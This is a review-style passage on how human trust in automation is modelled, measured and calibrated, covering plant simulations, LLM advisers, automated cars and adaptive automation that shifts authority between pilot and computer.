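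Lee and See keep Muir's three ideas but treat them as kinds of information about a machine, which they call performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An operator can learn about any of these at any time. Someone who reads the manual first will know the purpose and process before seeing any performance, and someone who learns on the job may never know the process.

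### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray (1992) used a similar simulated plant to study how trust changes from one trial to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to manual or automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten initial training trials, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced a fault that stopped a pump from responding accurately. Trust had risen slightly while the pump was reliable, and it fell steeply after both faults.

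Lee and Moray then fitted an equation to the ratings:

T(t) = φ1T(t−1) + A1P(t) + A1φ2P(t−1) + A2F(t) + A2φ3F(t−1) + a(t)

T is trust, P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 for a 15% error to 4 for a 35% error, or 0 if there is no fault. The letter t stands for the present trial and t−1 for the one before. The fitted values come from *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report.

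| Term | What it represents | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| φ1T(t−1) | Trust after the previous trial | 0.570 |
| A1P(t) | Performance in this trial | 0.062 |
| A1φ2P(t−1) | Performance in the previous trial | −0.013 |
| A2F(t) | A fault in this trial | −0.740 |
| A2φ3F(t−1) | A fault in the previous trial | +0.296 |
| a(t) | Random influences | None |

A fault in the previous trial has already lowered T(t−1). The previous-fault term has a plus sign because it cancels part of that loss, not because faults increase trust.

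Suppose the plant usually runs at 75% of its best performance. Without faults, the equation gives a steady trust rating of 8.5. If a pump then has a 30% error for one trial and performance drops to 55%, trust falls to 5.1. If everything then returns to normal, the next four ratings are 7.7, 8.1, 8.3 and 8.4. Trust recovers more slowly than it fell because each rating depends partly on the previous one. Once the fault has dropped out of the equation, 57% of any remaining shortfall carries over to each new trial.

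Lee and Moray left out trials further back because including them did not improve the fit. Older events still affect trust indirectly, since the previous rating reflects the one before it.

The equation may still overstate how easily trust recovers. In the example, about three-quarters of the lost trust returns after one good trial, and all of it returns eventually. Jieun Lee reports that in the experiment, trust did not return to its earlier level, although it partly recovered even while a fault continued. The equation allows for partial recovery during a fault if performance improves, as it might when people learn to work around the fault. But it cannot represent a lasting loss of trust in a machine that works perfectly again.

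Later studies of automated driving suggest that trust can recover fully. Jieun Lee describes one in which Kraus and colleagues studied cars that occasionally prompted the driver to take over. Trust dipped after a prompt, then carried on rising. This may be because the car detected that it had reached its limits and alerted the driver, whereas the faulty pump delivered the wrong amount. The evidence does not show which difference between the studies mattered.

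Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum, and that it needs measures of performance and faults specific to the experiment. Raeth and Reising had the second problem when they adapted the equation for combat pilots. They had to invent a fault code for complete failure because the original faults stopped at 35%. They also added danger as a factor and gave experienced pilots a longer memory in the model than inexperienced ones. The resulting predictions seem reasonable, but Raeth and Reising based these additions on their reading of the literature and did not fit them to pilots' ratings.

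### Trust, self-confidence and the choice of control

An operator who has lost trust in a pump may still leave it on automatic if controlling it by hand seems worse. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the thesis behind the work with Moray, therefore measured people's confidence in their manual control as well as their trust. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's bias towards manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the plant's three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results and showed that people's biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

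These figures may be compatible with the low average correlation between trust and reliance that Patton and Wickens found in their review. Patton and Wickens looked at whether people who trust automation more than others also use it more, whereas John Lee's model covered the same people over many trials and allowed for their individual biases. A cautious operator and an enthusiastic one who report the same trust might use automation to very different extents, yet both might use it less after a fault. Lee's time-series model also used earlier values to explain later ones, so some of its success may come from people's tendency to carry on as before.

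In 2006 Gao and Lee proposed a model of that tendency. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give its central equation:

P(n) = (1 − s)P(n−1) + s × d + ε(n)

Here P is the operator's preference for automatic over manual control, and n counts the times the operator reconsiders. The current case for automation is d, which is positive when automation looks better and negative when manual control does. How quickly the preference responds is set by s, and ε is random variation.

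Suppose s is 0.2 and the operator's preference has settled at +2 when a fault changes d to −2. Without random variation, the preference moves to 1.2, 0.56, 0.05 and then −0.36, so the operator changes to manual control only at the fourth reconsideration. These invented numbers show how an operator can keep using a machine for some time after the reason to use it has gone. After a repair, the same delay would keep the operator on manual control for a while.

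Trust also affects how much of a machine's behaviour operators see. *Trust in automation. Part II* and John Lee's thesis both found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more. They were then less likely to notice minor faults that would have lowered their trust. An operator who has switched to manual control may continue to distrust the automatic controller, because they can't see how well it would perform while it is off. Operators can regain trust in an aid that only gives advice, because they can still see whether the advice they ignored was right.

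### How much does each success or failure matter?

In an experiment with 75 people, Yang and colleagues measured how an automated aid's individual successes and failures affected trust in it. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. The aid then recommended one, and they could change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

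| Person's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On a simple average of these rows, a wrong recommendation lowered trust nearly three times as much as a right one raised it. Earlier experiments, including Lee and Moray's, had found a similar imbalance when failures were rare, and a rare failure might have a large effect simply because it is surprising. In this experiment, one group saw 12 failures in 40 trials, yet the aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of each change in trust.

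People ended up trusting the more reliable aids more. Average trust after the last trial was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in trust adding up, since people with a less reliable aid saw more failures.

Wrong recommendations lowered trust more when the person ended up with the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. But participants partly determined the outcome themselves, because those who started with the right answer ended up wrong only if they followed the aid. People may lose more trust when they have followed bad advice than when they have ignored it. An experiment would need to vary the outcome independently of the person's choice to separate these explanations.

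Trust also rose more when the aid was right and the person's first answer had been wrong. Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and count it as another bias. It could also be a sensible judgement, because a correct answer to a question the person found hard is better evidence of the aid's ability than a correct answer to an easy one. Similarly, Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on difficult ones. In the picture experiment, a wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust more when the person's first answer had been right, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

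### The Beta-distribution model

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) presents a model in which failures can affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with experience. The model represents trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Each success by the machine adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The predicted level of trust is the distribution's mean, α ÷ (α + β).

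In a hypothetical example, an operator starts with α at 6 and β at 4. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β.

| Event | α | β | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Ten successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 16 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Twelve more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 28 | 10 | 0.74 |

One failure undoes half the gain from ten successes, and the operator needs another 12 successes for trust to return to 0.80. The next failure reduces trust by only about 0.06, rather than 0.10, because the operator has more experience by then. If the machine is right 90% of the time, this operator's trust eventually settles at 0.75, so stable trust can differ from the machine's reliability.

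The Beta model explains slow recovery differently from Lee and Moray's equation. In their equation, trust stays low for a while after a fault because each rating depends on the last, but the effect fades within several trials. The Beta model counts every failure permanently. Later successes reduce a failure's share of the total, but each one has less effect as the total grows.

The difference matters if a machine changes. Suppose the operator in the example sees 500 successes at the start, which raises mean trust to 0.99. The machine then deteriorates and fails on ten of the next 20 tasks, but mean trust falls only to 0.94. Few real operators would stay so confident. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes a machine of constant ability, so it suits a stable product better than software that its maker keeps updating.

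They tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones warned of danger with 70%, 80% or 90% accuracy, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model learned from the other 38 people's reports and the person's own first ten, then received one more report every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation.

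This is good evidence that the Beta model works better for repeated tasks that either succeed or fail. However, Guo and Yang had to simplify the original equation before testing it, so that both models used only the drones' record of successes and failures. The Beta model also depends on people continuing to report their trust, and its error rose to 0.085 when they did so only every 25 trials. Designers who want a machine to respond to its operator's trust would have to decide how often it could interrupt to ask.

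### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

In the Beta model, the starting values of α and β represent the trust someone has before using the machine. Hoff and Bashir examined where this trust comes from in a 2015 review of studies published between 2002 and 2013. Jieun Lee describes the three layers of trust they distinguished.

Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the workload, the risk and the operator's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience of the machine. It starts with the machine's reputation and the operator's experience of similar technology, then changes as the operator uses the machine.

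The layers change at different speeds. A pilot who generally distrusts automation might come to trust a particular autopilot over several months, then trust it less for 20 minutes in a thunderstorm. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that situational trust is hard to track because the circumstances can change quickly and may have nothing to do with the machine. A sudden fall in an operator's trust rating therefore does not prove that the machine did something wrong. Neither Lee and Moray's equation nor the Beta model has a term for the weather or the operator's mood, so such a fall would appear random in either one.

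In the picture experiment, participants' general willingness to trust machines seems to have affected their overall level of trust in the aid more than their response to its successes and failures. They filled in a questionnaire about this willingness before they used the aid. After 40 trials, people who had scored ten points higher on the questionnaire had about 4.5 points more trust in an equally reliable aid. A ten-point increase in the aid's reliability raised trust by about 13 points. General willingness to trust had no significant effect on how much people adjusted their trust after a success or failure. It still influenced their level of trust at the end of the trials, which lasted only about nine minutes.

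Culture may also affect the response. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions* found that participants from the United States trusted the machine less than participants from India did and reacted more strongly when it missed something. Weights estimated in one country may therefore not apply to operators in another.

### Do people follow the same path?

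Average curves can hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang identified three groups among their 39 participants, and an average over all three would look like a smooth curve that describes only one of them. The trust of the "Bayesian decision makers" moved with the drones' performance and then settled down, roughly as the model predicted. The trust of the "oscillators" kept swinging widely. The "disbelievers" had very little trust throughout, and four participants reported almost none on nearly every trial.

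A statistical procedure sorted people into the groups by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted their trust. The oscillators are therefore partly people the model failed to fit. They might have been responding to something the model left out, such as how hard each picture was, and some may have given careless ratings. The disbelievers' ratings were consistently low, which is unlikely to be accidental.

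People in Jieun Lee's replication also operated the same plant very differently. Of the nine whose data she analysed, three controlled the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. Everyone had learned both methods in training and faced the same faults. Operators who settle on one method early get little evidence about the other, so a difference in first impressions could last.

In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated teams of such operators, who took turns with the automation and talked to each other about it. Their trust did not converge, and small early differences could lead to very different results. Many researchers had assumed that team members' trust would become more alike over time, but the supporting studies lasted only hours or days. The model's behaviour was consistent with data from real people, although a simulation can't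 show how often teams diverge in practice.

The Beta example suggests one way colleagues' trust could diverge. Two operators have a trust of 0.70 after seeing the same failure. One keeps using the machine, sees 12 successes and returns to 0.80. The other switches to manual control, sees no more successes and stays at 0.70. Conversation could close the gap if they compare what they have seen, or widen it if each talks mainly to people who already agree with them. Renata and Lee suggest that teams on long missions, such as deep-space flights, hold structured debriefs or use shared displays of how the automation has performed.

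## Does experience bring trust into line with what the machine can do?

When people find out fairly soon which of a machine's outputs were wrong, experience brings their trust closer to what the machine can do. Without that information, they may keep following a machine that is wrong every time. Even with good feedback, their trust may match the machine's average performance but not account for the situations in which it fails.

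### Why more trust is not better trust

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, point out that much research on explaining AI outputs tests whether explanations increase trust. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. In *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), a study of people working with an automated vehicle, participants trusted the system more when it gave false alarms than when it missed events. Yet they succeeded at the task more often, and understood the situation better, when the system missed events.

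People with a trusting disposition can be better at noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the failures of an aid whose reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily, both up and down.

Besides being calibrated, trust needs resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so it is poor if a machine's accuracy varies widely and a person's trust hardly changes. Specificity can be functional or temporal. When functional specificity is high, people trust each function or mode of a machine according to how well it works. When temporal specificity is high, their trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment.

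Suppose an aid in a chemical plant diagnoses the cause of each fault. Over a year, it is right about 95 of 100 electrical faults but only 55 of 100 leaks. An operator working alone would get 70 of each right. For each fault, the operator either follows the aid or ignores it.

| Operator's estimate of the aid's accuracy | What the operator does | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% for every fault | Always follows the aid | 150 |
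| 76% for electrical faults, 74% for leaks | Always follows the aid | 150 |
| 95% for electrical faults, 55% for leaks | Follows the aid only on electrical faults | 165 |
| 95% for electrical faults, 90% for leaks in dry weather, 20% for leaks in wet weather | Ignores the aid only on leaks in wet weather | 175 |

The last row assumes that half the leaks happen in wet weather. An operator who estimates 75% for everything is exactly right about the aid's average, but gets 15 fewer diagnoses right than one who knows the aid is poor at diagnosing leaks. Estimates of 76% and 74% rank the two kinds of fault correctly but have too little resolution to help, because both are above the operator's own accuracy of 70%. To do better, the operator has to learn which diagnoses were wrong and what they had in common.

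### Does distrust of one function spread to others?

In Muir and Moray's simulated milk plant, operators who came to distrust one function of a pump also distrusted its other function, which means their trust had low functional specificity. If the same happened with the diagnostic aid, its mistakes about leaks would also lower the operator's trust in its electrical diagnoses. An operator whose trust in both kinds of diagnosis fell below 70% would work alone and get 140 right, fewer than by always following the aid.

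People may also fail to distinguish between kinds of error. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested versions of an automated target-recognition system that had the same overall reliability but different false-alarm rates. Trust did not differ between the versions. That is reasonable as an overall judgement, but when false alarms are common, an operator should put less trust in an alarm and more in the system's silence. A single overall rating of trust cannot show whether people made that distinction.

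### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how good an adviser is by using it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards. The adviser was usually a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, right or wrong.

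The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how many participants switched to its side. Some groups learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | If right half the time | If always wrong |
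|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 psychology students at one American university. The fourth used 386 American adults recruited online, 263 of whom received advice while the rest acted as human advisers.

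In the first two experiments, the adviser's record made a large difference when participants received feedback and none when they didn't. But these experiments took place at different times, and the last conversation was about a question the participant had been very unsure of. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

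In the third experiment, the adviser's last argument was always for the wrong answer, so the 67% of people with a previously helpful adviser who followed that argument gave up a correct answer. They had learned from the adviser's record, and four good answers out of four are fair evidence that an adviser is good. But their trust did not drop when the adviser went wrong, so it had too little temporal specificity.

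People also made less use of an adviser's bad record than they could have. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because its disagreement confirms your answer. Yet in the first experiment, 61% of people switched to the answer of an adviser they had seen fail four times. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so the main problem was that they didn't act on their distrust.

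Even without feedback, people resisted some false arguments. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the adviser persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Unlike in the milk plant, where distrust had spread too far, this resistance did not make people more sceptical of the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

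### Why did reliance start high?

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation switched to its answer, before it had any track record, compared with 50% for human advisers. The researchers had expected people to start out wary of the AI and defer to it once it had a good record. Experiments with simulated plants in the 1990s had also suggested that trust builds slowly with success.

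The AI's reputation can explain only part of this. The researchers did not tell participants in the fourth experiment what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with an AI guessed correctly. In the third, some participants received only a one-line hint, labelled as from an AI assistant, that named an answer without giving a reason. Across all conditions, 17% followed the hint on the last question, while 42% followed an AI that argued for its answer. If the AI's reputation had been the main cause, participants should have followed the hints nearly as often.

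The arguments were probably more important. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while they used it in 13%. Participants in the first two experiments also had little reason to defend their own answers, only 49% of which were right, about the same as guessing.

Reliance started at 83%, so good experience could not add much. In the fourth experiment, it rose to 90% by the last conversation with a consistently helpful AI, but the increase was not significant. However, this comparison was biased against finding an increase, because the AI had argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. In an unplanned analysis, Jones and colleagues compared conversations with equal shares of true and false advice and found that reliance rose from 74% to 90%, though another version of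 the analysis gave a weaker result. A good record may increase reliance somewhat, but the clearest effect of experience was that people relied less on advisers they had seen fail.

These experiments used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. Each person had five short conversations in one sitting. The bad advisers were designed to give bad advice, whereas an assistant in ordinary use makes mistakes among many correct answers. Those mistakes could be harder to learn from, though people might check more carefully when they have something to lose.

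### Machines that get better

Software often improves after people have started using it. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied how this affects trust in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Participants saw a pattern of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and judged which colour covered more of it. The true split was 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer each time. Over 300 trials, its reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others.

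People whose aid got worse lost trust in it after a delay, roughly as one would hope. People whose aid improved also trusted it less and less, and their trust did not recover even when the aid was perfect. In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Their trust rose as the aid improved, then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that designers should release an improving system only once it is reasonably reliable, at about 70%. Earlier research supports a similar threshold for a different reason. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, aids that are less than about 70% to 75% reliable may leave people worse off than no aid. The evidence that a bad start permanently ruins trust is weaker. The researchers recruited the 70% group later, for a separate experiment, and in the first 50 trials this group trusted its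 aid less than the other group had trusted an aid that was right only half the time.

Participants never learned whether they or the aid had been right, which probably explains some of the odd results. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time judges the aid by how often it agrees with them. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree with a 50% reliable aid on half the trials and with a perfect aid on 70%. A 50-point improvement in reliability then looks like a 20-point improvement, which limits how closely trust can follow reliability. A more skilled judge would see more of the improvement. Trust did follow reliability more closely among people with more confidence in their own ability, which fits this explanation, although confident people are not always skilled.

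Better-calibrated trust did not lead to better results either. People whose aid started at 50% became more accurate as it improved, even though they said they trusted it less, so they were presumably following some of its advice. People whose aid started at 70% trusted it more as it improved, but their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even when the aid was perfect.

### Cars that hand back control

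Kraus and colleagues found that trust dipped after an automated car first asked its driver to take over, then recovered. They reported two driving-simulator experiments in 2019. In the first, 31 people played a game on a tablet while riding in a car that could drive itself and overtake on a motorway. They rated their trust repeatedly on a scale from 1 to 7.

Among participants whose car worked without a fault, trust rose from 4.9 at the start to 5.7 after seven overtaking manoeuvres. The other participants' car malfunctioned halfway through the drive, pulled over and stopped safely. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre.

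After a second take-over request near the end, however, trust fell in both groups and had not recovered when the drive ended one manoeuvre later. Drivers may have begun to see the requests as a pattern rather than an exception, or they may have needed more time to regain trust. Kraus and colleagues left the question open.

It is also unclear whether the drivers' trust should have recovered so quickly. Recovery makes sense if the malfunction was a rare event with a safe outcome, but not if it revealed a weakness that could cause a crash in heavier traffic, and the drivers had no way to know which it was. The experiments tracked changes in trust but did not measure how reliable the car was, so they cannot show whether the drivers ended up trusting it the right amount.

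### Telling people about a machine's limits

If people cannot see a machine's limits, its makers can describe them. In the second experiment by Kraus and colleagues, with 47 people, some learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop, and also experienced such a stop in practice. This did not significantly lower their initial trust, which hardly changed when the malfunction came. People without the explanation lost about half a point of trust, then regained most of it. With only 11 to 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on initial trust.

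The explanation may have made people's trust more specific by helping them see the malfunction as a particular weakness and not a sign of general unreliability. It may also have simply reassured them. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether informed drivers became more careful near large white lorries.

In the target-recognition study, telling people the system's false-alarm rate increased their trust whether the rate was low or high, but did not make their trust more sensitive to differences in that rate.

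Ventura and colleagues ran a larger test in which 418 people in Britain judged an AI system for detecting skin cancer. For each of 15 pictures of skin lesions, participants saw the system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable its prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. Beforehand, one group had seen no example predictions, while others had seen confident ones, unconfident ones or both. Another group had also seen that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

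This demonstration affected people's ratings of individual cases but not their answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system. Even for individual cases, the gap between trust and the system's performance differed from that of the group that had seen no examples on only three of six performance measures. Which 15 cases a person saw made more difference than anything they had been told.

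Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. Participants got no feedback on which predictions were correct, so this result is consistent with what Jones and colleagues found without feedback. It is not strong evidence on its own, because the researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time.

### Visible, prompt and frequent errors

People can sometimes learn which advice to trust without being told when it is wrong, but they need to be able to recognize the errors themselves. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessed the dates of historical events with advice from others. The participants learned which advisers were good without any feedback, possibly because a date centuries out, or a very wide range of dates, was obviously poor advice. A two-choice question gives no such clue, and a fluent argument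 can make a wrong answer look sensible.

Errors also have to be frequent enough to show a pattern. Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 99% to 95% and an operator uses it for 20 cases a day. The operator has a 36% chance of seeing no errors on the first day after the change. Over five days the aid will make about five errors instead of one, which an attentive operator might notice. But if the operator recognises only one error in five, the errors they see will increase from about one every 25 days to one every five, and the change could go unnoticed for weeks.

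The evidence for prompt feedback is less direct, since none of these experiments compared immediate and delayed feedback. The results of career or financial advice, for example, are hard to learn from because they arrive months later, after many other things have affected them. Long use does not guarantee good judgement. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, during which daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, 48% of answers were correct, and people's belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by 35 percentage points. The surveys had only 21 to 36 participants and no comparison group, so they can't show that using AI caused the overconfidence.

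Even errors that are frequent and quickly visible may not bring trust into line with what the machine can do. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they did not change their estimate.

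Some of this apparent stubbornness may be reasonable. Suppose someone believes that an AI is right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier observations. Under the Beta model, one success should raise the estimate to 73% and one failure should lower it to 64%. Many people would not bother to move a slider by three points. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their reports when the outcome was further from what they expected, which fits this explanation. However, they could not tell whether people whose reports stayed the same had learned nothing or had changed their estimate slightly without reporting it.

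## Can a system adjust its own authority or correct its operator's trust?

Experience often fails to bring people's trust into line with what a machine can do, so some engineers have tried to design machines that help correct the mismatch. Some machines change their own authority, taking on work when the operator is overloaded and handing it back when the operator's attention drifts. Others keep the same authority but change what the operator sees, for example by warning someone who seems to rely on the machine too much. Both approaches have worked in experiments, but mostly when researchers supplied information that a system in real use would have to estimate.

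To do either, the system estimates the operator's state, compares it with what the task needs, and then changes its authority or its display. Suppose the operator of a chemical plant should check an automatic pump every five minutes, and the system detects that ten minutes have passed without a check. If the operator is busy with a leak elsewhere, the system should probably take over more of the work. If the operator assumes that the pump never fails, the system should return control of the pump to the operator or show a reminder. The system therefore has to estimate why the operator missed the check.

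### Tasks that either could do

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea of changing authority during use to a 1974 University of Illinois project on artificial intelligence in cockpits, sponsored by the US Air Force. According to the engineer William Rouse, the researchers found that the pilot and computer sometimes chose actions that were reasonable separately but conflicted with each other. Fitts's list of what people and machines do better gave the researchers little help in dividing the work. They realised that the pilot and the computer could each do many of the tasks acceptably, so those tasks did not have to be assigned permanently to either. In 1977 Rouse proposed moving tasks back and forth to keep the operator's workload near its best level from moment to moment.

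Adaptive automation initiates changes to its own level of automation during use. It needs a rule for when to change, and Inagaki sorts these rules by what triggers the change.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A warship's defences operate automatically when an attack leaves the crew too little time to respond | The same event may overload one operator and not another |
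| A measurement of the operator | Automation takes over a task when heart rate, pupil size or errors suggest overload | The measurement may come too late, or react to a brief fluctuation |
| A model of the operator | A program predicts overload from the combination of tasks the person is doing | The model may not fit the person |

The Air Force's Pilot's Associate programme tried two ways of sharing work with fighter pilots. Raeth and Reising report that in one, crews decided before a mission what the automation would do in each phase. In the other, a computer estimated the pilot's workload in flight and proposed changes, which the pilot could refuse. Raeth and Reising wanted to move beyond automation that keeps asking for permission, which they called the "mother may I" approach. Their model of pilot trust was meant to predict how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over.

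Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, in *Teaming with Technology*, found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. But reducing workload does little good if the operator has stopped checking the machine.

### Ten minutes of manual control

The system can hand some work back to that operator. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this with simulator tasks like those in the 1992 complacency experiment. In three 30-minute sessions, participants again had other work to do while catching failures that a computer missed, this time in engines.

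One group took over the engine monitoring from the computer for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few failures had to take over. For everyone else, the computer monitored the engines throughout. All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, even though the computer was monitoring the engines again.

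This is a large benefit from only 10 minutes of manual control out of 90. Bainbridge had recommended brief spells of manual control to preserve skill, and this experiment gives a second reason for them. The manual control may have taught people what a failing engine looks like, or the change of task may have refreshed their attention. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison groups had no interruption of any kind.

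Handing work back only to people who need it may be more efficient, but it is harder to do outside a laboratory. The researchers had created the failures themselves, so they could count how many each person missed. In a plant, nobody can make that count, because nobody knows about a failure that both the computer and the operator overlooked. A fixed schedule avoids this problem, but it interrupts some operators who were already checking well.

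### The rejected take-off

A system can wait for a quiet moment to hand work back, but an emergency may leave a person no time to take part in the decision. Inagaki's example is an engine failure on the runway. Before take-off, the crew calculate a speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they should stop, and if it fails above that speed, they should take off and then make an emergency landing. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and start to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure.

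Inagaki compared the expected losses when the pilot decides with those when the computer decides. In a simplified version with invented figures, 50 of every 1,000 engine alerts are false. A needless stop causes 1 unit of harm, a stop that begins too late causes 100, and a correct decision causes none. A computer that stops the aircraft at every alert makes 50 needless stops per 1,000 alerts, causing 50 units of harm.

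Well below V1, a pilot has time to recognise 40 of the 50 false alerts and makes only ten needless stops, which count as 10 units. Just below V1, the pilot also hesitates and brakes too late in 19 of the 950 real failures (2%). This raises the total to 1,910 units, so the computer becomes a much better choice.

Inagaki likewise concludes in the full analysis that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. In between, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

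The result contradicts the widely held principle of cockpit design that a person should always have the final say over automation. Rouse had similarly argued in 1988 that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. An aid that waits for instructions may therefore do nothing when the person most needs it. Some combat aircraft already have a computer that pulls up without being told to if the pilot ignores a warning of approaching ground.

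One counterexample refutes a universal principle, but whether a particular aircraft should brake automatically depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how often it occurs. If a needless stop just below V1 did 50 units of harm instead of 1, the computer's total would be 2,500 and the pilot's 2,400, so the pilot should decide.

An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki suggested displaying "Abort" or "Go" instead. In a 1999 experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between pilot and computer.

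### Who should change the setting?

With adaptable automation, the person changes the level of automation. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot, since pilots can adjust how much it does at any time. People who make the change themselves know it has happened and can consider things the computer can't measure, such as a colleague's remark that a sensor has been malfunctioning.

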